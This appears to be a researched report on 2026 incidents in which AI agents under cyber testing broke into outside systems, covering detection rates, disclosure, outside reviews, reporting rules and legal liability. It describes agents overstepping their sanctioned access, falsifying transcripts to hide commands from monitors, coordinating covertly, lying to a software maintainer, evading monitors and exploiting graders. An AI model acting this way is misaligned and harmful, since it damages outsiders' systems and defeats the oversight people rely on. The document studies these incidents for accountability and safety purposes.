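A test in which a behaviour never occurs sets only a loose upper limit on its rate. With independent runs, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were that high, the behaviour would be absent from all the runs only about 5% of the time. For 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.3%, or one in 333, which is about 70 times the rate of one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. Evaluators who saw no break-ins in 1,000 runs therefore couldn't tell whether a model breaks into real systems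 once in 23,500 runs or once in 500.

Common behaviour is much easier to detect than rare behaviour. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would include at least one such action about 90% of the time.

The figure of one in 23,500 is uncertain. Six cases would be compatible with anything from about one in 51,000 to one in 11,000 if the runs were independent, but they were not, because four of the six were attempts at the same task by the same model, with the same badly chosen company name. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or one in 47,000.

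The average also hides differences between tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic had run the task with the badly chosen name 400 times. The four break-ins on that task would then be a rate of one in 100, and the remaining two cases would be a rate of about one in 70,000 across all other tasks. A set of 1,000 test runs that included that task 100 times would have about a 63% chance of showing a break-in, compared with less than 2% for a set that left it out. The choice of tasks can therefore matter more than the number of runs, and repeating a task that gives the agent no reason to leave its environment does little to improve detection.

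### Why the rate on an open network is unknown

Anthropic's figure does not show how often an agent breaks into a real system once it has found an internet connection, because many of the agents in the 141,006 runs may never have discovered theirs. The rate among agents that did reach the internet must be higher, but how much higher depends on how many of them there were:

| Share of the 141,006 runs that reached the internet (hypothetical) | Number of runs | Rate of break-ins among them |
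|---|---|---|
| All | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 14,101 | 1 in 2,350 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,410 | 1 in 235 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 141 | 1 in 24 |

Adding the fourth incident doesn't improve the estimate, because its run was not among the 141,006. Dividing all seven affected runs by 481 million would give about one in 69 million, but that figure is even less meaningful, because the wider search deliberately included many kinds of records, and about 98% of them showed no sign of internet access.

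AISI's test comes closer to measuring behaviour on an open network, since every agent had a connection from the start. Agents overstepped in about one run in 12, but that rate counts lesser actions as well as break-ins, and every run used the same difficult exercise. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which an agent overstepped, so the rate also depends heavily on how often the institute ran that model.

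Both organisations could have missed cases, which would make their counts too low. A better estimate would need the number of runs in which an agent used an outside connection, broken down by model and task, and a measurement of the share of cases the search catches. Anthropic could work out much of this from transcripts it already has. Collecting new data on a live network would mean giving agents an open connection thousands of times and exposing outsiders to whatever they did.

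## Reporting a finding and acting on it

When a monitor or a transcript search finds an unsanctioned action, the testers rarely know its full extent. They have to stop the tests and warn people before they understand what happened, and the public will want an explanation soon afterwards.

### Stopping the tests and warning people

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began its review, because some transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. It reported a week later that it had not identified the three incidents until 24 July. AISI also acted on partial knowledge when it ended every run within about an hour of its network alert. Stopping by mistake usually delays testing by a few days, but continuing can do far more harm, as OpenAI found after it let its tests continue in June.

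Outsiders need a quick warning because stolen credentials keep working until their owners replace them. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after it found the incidents, although it could not reach one of them at first. AISI notified GitHub before publishing anything. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left on the site and alerted the users the agents had approached.

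A victim who gets no warning has to assume that a criminal is responsible. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

An outside evaluator also has to report the finding to the developer, who can help explain the agent's behaviour. The two have to negotiate how to share the evidence, because transcripts can contain sensitive information about the people and systems involved. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts of the July test, while a larger group worked from redacted copies.

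### How long disclosure took

The table lists the disclosures in roughly the order they became public. "Discovery" is when an organisation learned that agents it had built or was testing were responsible.

| Made public in 2026 | Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 10 days | Hugging Face already knew of the breach | 1 day |
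| 30 July | Anthropic: first three incidents | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days; longer for one organisation | 6 days |
| 4 August | AISI: July test | 3 days | Within 7 days | 7 days |
| 4 August | OpenAI: model in Irregular's test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| About 5 August | Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 4 September | OpenAI: German wiki | Unclear | Not reported | Outsiders published it, 103 days after agents began posting links there |
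| 9 September | Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | At most 39 days | At most 39 days |
| September | Google: Gemini | About 2 months | Not reported | A month or more |
| September | OpenAI: US government websites and other organisations | Not reported | More than 100 notices sent by 26 September | Not reported |
| October | Anthropic: forms submitted on real websites | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
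| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic: fuller accounts of the July test | 3 days | Within 7 days | 87 days |

In the three July cases with known dates, publication came within a week of discovery, but discovery itself took far longer in most of Anthropic's and Google's cases. Publishing sooner after discovery would therefore have done little for the people whose systems the agents had entered months earlier.

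Publication helped other developers find their own cases. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. It may also have helped Google, which learned of Gemini's break-ins at the end of July, though the timing alone doesn't prove that. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

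The wiki case became public through an outside group, Nightingale Collective, which found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI responded that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. A reporting rule based on damage would miss these posts, because posts on a dormant wiki do little damage, but they showed that agents meant to work separately were exchanging answers. OpenAI promised a framework for such cases, and Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process with criteria for what to publish and when. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks companies first need a way to detect agents communicating, since they can't disclose activity they haven't seen.

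### Anthropic's July account and its correction

Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the incidents and warned that details might change. It blamed operations more than alignment. It noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, which was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", although three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend.

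Anthropic corrected its first account in stages. On 31 August, 32 days after that account, it wrote that the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. On 9 September it withdrew its strong claims about the models' beliefs, which it attributed partly to wanting to disclose quickly. Haste had also contributed to Anthropic missing the January incident. The encouraging sign about the newest model had not held up well in replays.

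The July account was mostly reliable on the facts that outsiders needed first, such as which kinds of systems the agents had entered and how. The error was mainly in the explanation. Investigators can establish that an agent copied a database by reading the records, but judging what the agent believed took weeks of replays. Anthropic could have published the facts on 30 July and left open the question of what the agents believed.

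AISI did roughly that five days later. After a week of work, it reported what the agents had done and said it could not yet be certain when they understood that their actions were real. It gave a fuller explanation in October.

Waiting for a complete explanation would have delayed other developers' reviews and kept the public from learning of the incidents until September. But a first explanation often reaches more people than its correction, and a company has an interest in blaming a faulty connection instead of its model. Anthropic reduced the risk of misleading people by releasing the transcript of the PyPI attack, which let outsiders check its interpretation.

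### METR's reviews

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each asked METR for an outside review. As of early December, METR appears to have published findings only on OpenAI's case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

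OpenAI had planned for the review to take two days. The reviewers' first draft raised questions about how the company had assembled its data, and their second noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each draft and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The reviewers also corrected basic misunderstandings during the extra visits. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

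Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had earlier described the goal as stealing test solutions.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and managed to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers checked contained small-scale falsification of this kind. Searching transcripts for misconduct can therefore miss commands that agents have hidden. Testers can guard against this by comparing transcripts with a second log that agents can't alter.

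The review was narrow. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It covered what the agents did and why, so it is little help in judging how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. There was also so much material that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

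OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they reported that no unexplained redaction had removed information important to their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the published version. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

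Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the 91-page review appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

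A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested that legislation might have to require this for severe incidents. OpenAI was willing to supply more data, which answers part of the complaint, but the reviewers had no way to compel the company to let them return.

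Anthropic's agreement with METR gives wider access. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The work covers all four incidents and has an initial term of eight weeks, which Anthropic says the two sides can extend. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR review AISI's own incident, and in late October Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was still sharing transcripts for that review.

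Evaluators may see evidence that the public does not, as two other METR reviews of Anthropic illustrate. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. METR saw much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

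METR also runs its own tests. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of them had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders, and that a more detailed update would follow.

### Which reporting duties cover a test

Most of these organisations disclosed their cases without a clear legal duty to do so. The rules that come closest to requiring disclosure differ in whom they bind and how soon a report is due.

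| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Recipient of reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025; powers to fine since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | The AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents |
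| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An incident is serious if it leads to:

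- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

None of the 2026 cases clearly meets this definition. The closest are those in which agents obtained personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. In the January incident, for example, the agent read one person's personal information, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

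The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. That description poorly fits a capture-the-flag task accidentally connected to the internet.

The code of practice goes further than the Act's own duty, because its signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development, and the provision setting its five-day deadline mentions cyberattacks. If the break-ins counted as serious incidents, OpenAI's report would have been due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July, the day before Anthropic's public disclosure. The code asks for a report to the AI Office that covers the chain of events, the harm and the root cause, so a blog post would not have been enough. OpenAI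 has said it is working with dozens of regulators worldwide. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so only the Act's own duty could apply to it.

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" that involve models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers seldom publish their training figures, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds that threshold. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and no 2026 case came near that scale.

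The fourth kind has no such requirement. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover agents that falsified their transcripts there. If their conduct also showed the necessary increase in risk, which is debatable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to file a report.

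Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test is harder to fit under SB 53, because the agent deceived a software maintainer rather than Anthropic. The law could require a report about a falsified transcript but not about malicious code that an agent sent to a stranger.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's definitions and would leave much the same gap, but its reporting deadline would be considerably shorter. If it had applied in July and the Hugging Face case had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report by about 23 July.

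The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, was signed on 29 September, too late for most of these cases. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments do not require anyone to report an incident by a given date, but an auditor could check whether staff stop a test when a monitor raises an alarm.

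The fixed deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so none would have brought the January case to light before August. The European and state rules place reporting duties on developers, not on evaluators such as AISI or Irregular, which may be the first to learn of an incident.

### What a finding changes in training

Both companies interrupted training after the incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of GPT-6 Astra's, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and restarted the main run on 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still paused at the end of August.

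Anthropic had acted on similar signs before. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that the faulty tasks it missed contributed to the summer's incidents.

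Anthropic's decision to leave its training on impossible tasks out of the final Mythos 5 shows what can go wrong when a developer has no test for one side of a trade-off. The company had some evidence of the training's possible drawbacks but little evidence of the problems it might prevent. It didn't compare the released model with a version that had more training in respecting limits until after the incidents. The version with more training showed less biased reasoning.

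Anthropic's new pre-release tests fill part of that gap. They can change a release only if a bad result leads someone to delay or retrain the model, and the results are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm at rates the company calls concerning, but it says uncertainty about the set-up makes it hard to know how concerning. Without a threshold fixed in advance, a company under pressure to release can accept almost any improvement on the previous model as good enough.

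OpenAI also now decides earlier whether its own staff can use a model. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. A check made only before release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because it was an internal prototype never intended for release.

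### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and included the unfavourable result of AISI's earlier simulations in the system card. AISI published its fuller report 25 days later, which found that attacks were even more frequent.

Two days before the release, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". AISI had tested the model with its cyber classifiers off, but they are on in the public version. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen these protections. OpenAI could reasonably argue that AISI had measured what the model would attempt without the protections it was released with.

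That argument depends on the monitor, and OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and when testers instructed it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI had no evidence that it would do so uninstructed. Still, a developer that relies on monitoring to make up for a model's tendency to overstep needs that monitoring to keep working as models improve.

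OpenAI kept revising its account after the release. On 9 September it added a caveat to the system card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Readers who saw only the first version would have had less reason to doubt the good results.

AISI could not have prevented the release. It tests under voluntary agreements, and neither it nor the American centre has the power to demand a model, set a passing score or delay a launch. Their influence comes from what they tell developers before a release, what they tell their governments and what they publish. A developer can also decline to take part, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, responded that the UK could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models before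 release.

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. These powers took effect in August 2026 and apply to models already on the market, so they don't provide a routine check before release.

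## The law when a test agent enters someone else's system

When a test agent breaks into someone else's system, only the people and organisations behind it can be liable, because an agent is not a legal person and no court can convict it or order it to pay damages. Those who may be liable are the tester who runs the exercise, the developer who supplies the model, and any contractor who builds the test environment. OpenAI filled all three roles when its agents entered Hugging Face. Irregular and its customers shared them, while AISI ran other companies' models in its own environment.

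The wording of the relevant statutes is settled, but no court appears to have applied them to a break-in by an agent under test. How they apply is therefore a matter of opinion, even where lawyers have published confident views.

### The UK offences

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, but the intended access must itself be unauthorised. A tester who sends an agent to break into a simulated company intends only access that the tester has permitted.

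*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes a similar view. It finds no apparent intent of this kind in the Hugging Face case. It also suggests that the law may have a gap, since carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm may not be an offence.

Section 3 fills part of that gap. It applies to a person who does or causes an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether the act will impair the computer or its data. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. Deleting a company's records would count as impairment, but reading them probably would not. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. A tester who is unaware that an agent has left the exercise doesn't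 know this, however careless the set-up was.

AISI is a special case because it is part of the government. By a long-standing rule, a statute binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. The institute may therefore be immune from prosecution, but that would not automatically protect its staff.

### The US offences

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also makes it a crime to recklessly cause damage through such access.

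*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that this second provision could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it a link to outside networks. These facts could show recklessness about damage, but do not show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. The two precedents the paper cites do not resolve this problem, because both defendants had deliberately sent software into other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program did more damage than he had expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that drivers had adequately alleged intent against a carmaker whose remote update caused unintended damage.

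Courts also have to decide who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts for a user. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's instructions went through the user's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court treated the assistant, "however advanced", as a tool.

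On this reasoning, AISI would be a more natural defendant than Anthropic for the July test, because the institute set the task and ran the agents from its own machines. But no tester asked for a break-in, whereas Perplexity's users had asked for what the assistant did. The ruling was also preliminary, and the court left open whether a more autonomous agent, or one whose developer's servers contact a website directly, would change the result. Stockopedia reported that one of the judges asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent.

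Former federal prosecutors and officials interviewed for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) gave differing assessments. Michael Zweiback thought the Justice Department could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that ran it.

### Mistakes, choices and ignored warnings

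The table applies these offences to three kinds of case from 2026. The entries are interpretations of the statutes, not predictions of what a prosecutor would do.

| Fact pattern | UK: unauthorised access | UK: reckless impairment | US: intentional access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access opened by mistake (Irregular's tests) | Unlikely; testers intended only permitted access | Unlikely; testers did not know of an unauthorised act | Unlikely; nobody intended to enter an outside system |
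| Access opened on purpose (AISI) | Unlikely, for the same reason | Unlikely until staff learn of the act | Unlikely, though some lawyers would argue recklessness |
| Run left going after a warning (OpenAI) | Open; depends on what staff knew | Open; strongest if staff knew agents were acting without permission | Open; depends on whether continuing shows intent |

A mistake about the internet connection is the testers' best defence to a criminal charge, because even an unreasonable mistake can mean that they lacked the necessary knowledge or intent. The defence would not cover anything they did after discovering the mistake. Anthropic halted its tests on the day it began its review, so that question did not arise in its case.

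AISI could not rely on such a mistake, because it knew that its agents could reach strangers' systems and had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models. But opening a connection is not itself unauthorised, since agents can use it to download public tools. AISI also stopped the runs soon after its alert.

The law is least certain when testers continue after a warning. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man who had accidentally set a mattress alight woke up, saw the fire and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then failed to act on it. A prosecutor could argue that the same reasoning applies to testers who learn that their agent is inside a stranger's system and leave it running. It is unclear whether a court would extend the rule to computer misuse. Under the related American doctrine of wilful blindness, courts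 treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

OpenAI's warnings were less specific than this. The June alert concerned the ExploitGym run, not an intrusion into a named outside company. Different employees also saw different parts of the problem, and US courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what several employees knew to show what their company knew. The ignored alert is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of a crime.

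### Civil claims

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. They do not have to prove intent. Leaving a network misconfigured could easily count as a failure to take reasonable care if a careful tester would have checked it.

Much would depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May had already shown that agents look beyond their assigned target. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that study, but 90 did not count because it had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. This shows that agents would use unintended methods, but it is weaker evidence that they would attack another company. Mishcon de Reya expects that later testers will find it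 harder to claim they did not know of the risk, now that the Hugging Face case is widely known.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because courts in England and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as the cost of an investigation, when nobody suffered injury or property damage. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived mostly lost time, which would be a problem for a claim against AISI, even though people can sue the British government for negligence.

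Some forms of liability do not depend on carelessness. Under the common law, a tiger's keeper generally has to pay for the harm the tiger does, even if its cage was properly locked. This is stricter than the comparison Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made to Tucker, in which the owner is responsible for failing to lock the cage. Extending the common law rule to AI agents would be a large step for a court. Product liability is also unsettled. As The Next Web observed, a court would first have to decide whether an autonomous agent counts as a defective product. A new EU directive resolves part of this by treating software as a product, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would do little for the victims of a test, because a model still under development has not reached the market and companies cannot claim under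 the directive.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, and responding to an intrusion can easily cost more than that. They would still have to prove a violation, including intentional access. They can't sue under the Act for negligent software design, which could help a developer whose main fault was training a model badly.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule could apply to both developers and evaluators. It does not create a new kind of claim, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

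**Contracts and platform rules.** A contract between a laboratory and an evaluator can determine which of them ultimately pays, for example by requiring one to cover the other's losses. It cannot authorise entry into a stranger's system or take away the stranger's right to sue. A dispute between Anthropic and Irregular would therefore depend largely on what their agreement required about internet access and who had to check it. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts entitle them to be told when an incident in a supplier's environment reaches them.

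In AISI's case, the firm thinks breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim. GitHub confirmed to AISI that the agents had violated its terms of service. It is less clear whether AISI was bound by terms that its agent accepted. Under laws in most US states, an automated program can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, but those laws date from an era of automatic ordering systems. They were not written for an agent that opens accounts under invented names against its operator's wishes. GitHub has already suspended the account, which is the obvious remedy.

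A misrepresentation claim would probably fail in the same case. Mythos 5 lied to the maintainer, but the claim generally requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer a loss, and the maintainer refused the change.

**Personal data.** Data protection law is a greater risk for a careless tester because its penalties do not always require intent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, authorities can fine an organisation for a negligent infringement. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. If a UK tester's agent copied a customer database, recklessness might therefore be enough for a charge even where the Computer Misuse Act would require knowledge. The offence is punishable only by a fine, and a prosecutor would still have to show that the tester had obtained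 the data through the agent.

These laws apply to organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. A tester can argue that it never decided to collect anything, but that argument is much weaker for the transcript, which the tester chooses to keep and which may contain everything the agent read. European rules may not cover an American company whose agent read only Americans' data. In the Hugging Face case, the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but it is not clear whether these contained personal data.

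### Protection for security research

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. It guides federal prosecutors but does not bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change it.

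The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act without a comparable defence. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at adding one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

The American policy assumes a researcher who has chosen a system and wants to find its flaws. Testers have that purpose when they attack their own cyber range, but there they can authorise the attack themselves and don't need protection. The policy fits badly when agents enter a system that nobody planned to target. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face to learn about their test, not to make Hugging Face safer. The policy depends on the purpose of accessing the particular computer, which weakens any argument that the evaluation as a whole served security. It would also be hard to call a test "designed to avoid harm" if the agents had an open connection and nobody was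 monitoring them.

Many companies promise not to sue researchers who report flaws under the company's published rules. These promises are unlikely to protect testers whose agent enters a company's system, because the rules commonly prohibit taking other people's data or deceiving staff, and an agent that doesn't know it has left the exercise will not have read them.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

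The EU AI Act allows providers to test certain high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, on real people before release. Article 60 requires the provider to get a testing plan approved by a national authority, register the test, limit it to six months with one possible extension, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider remains liable for any damage.

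Article 61 requires people's consent before they take part in a test. They must first receive clear information about the test's aims, duration and conditions, and about their right to withdraw without giving a reason. They must then agree freely, and the provider must document their consent. This is workable in the job applicant example because the provider knows who is applying.

Testing under Article 60 is much harder with a general-purpose agent. The article covers systems for particular uses on the Act's high-risk list, and attacking a simulated network is not one of them. Real-world testing must also help to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas AISI's test measured how well models could hack. Even if the rules had applied, AISI could not have asked the GitHub maintainer for consent beforehand, because the agent chose the project during the run.

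The Act's text gives little support for a broader reading that treats every test with a live internet connection as real-world testing. Under that reading, testers would need consent from anyone an agent might contact, which would in practice ban open connections. Under the narrower reading, tests like AISI's fall outside Article 60, and the ordinary law on hacking, data protection and liability applies instead. The EU's main directive on hacking requires member states to criminalise intentional access, so it leaves much the same gap for recklessness as the British and American statutes.

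### Investigations and lawsuits

US authorities have made several statements about criminal liability but announced few steps towards imposing it. In June, before the incidents became public, an executive order directed prosecutors to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Tucker reported that, as of 24 September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into the test incidents. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, a description that would exclude accidental break-ins. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that his department would investigate anyone in AI who violated criminal law. Senator Josh Hawley has opened a congressional inquiry.

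Legislation could also reduce liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption, which he opposed. Tucker compares the possible dispute to the one over Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.

State governments moved faster. On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). In late September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The request was part of a lawsuit Florida had begun in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

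The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought the first suit to test the hacking laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, dated 29 September. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers a person who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or "causes" someone else's access. That wording makes it easier to connect OpenAI to its agents' actions, but the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI does not remove that requirement.

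Since Hugging Face has not sued, the nonprofit must also show that it suffered a loss of its own. It cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. The nonprofit wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

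On 12 November, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers much more than security tests. Its examples include an agent that allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that allegedly gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. A court could find that claim harder to decide than whether one company ignored a particular alert.

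California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. The suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

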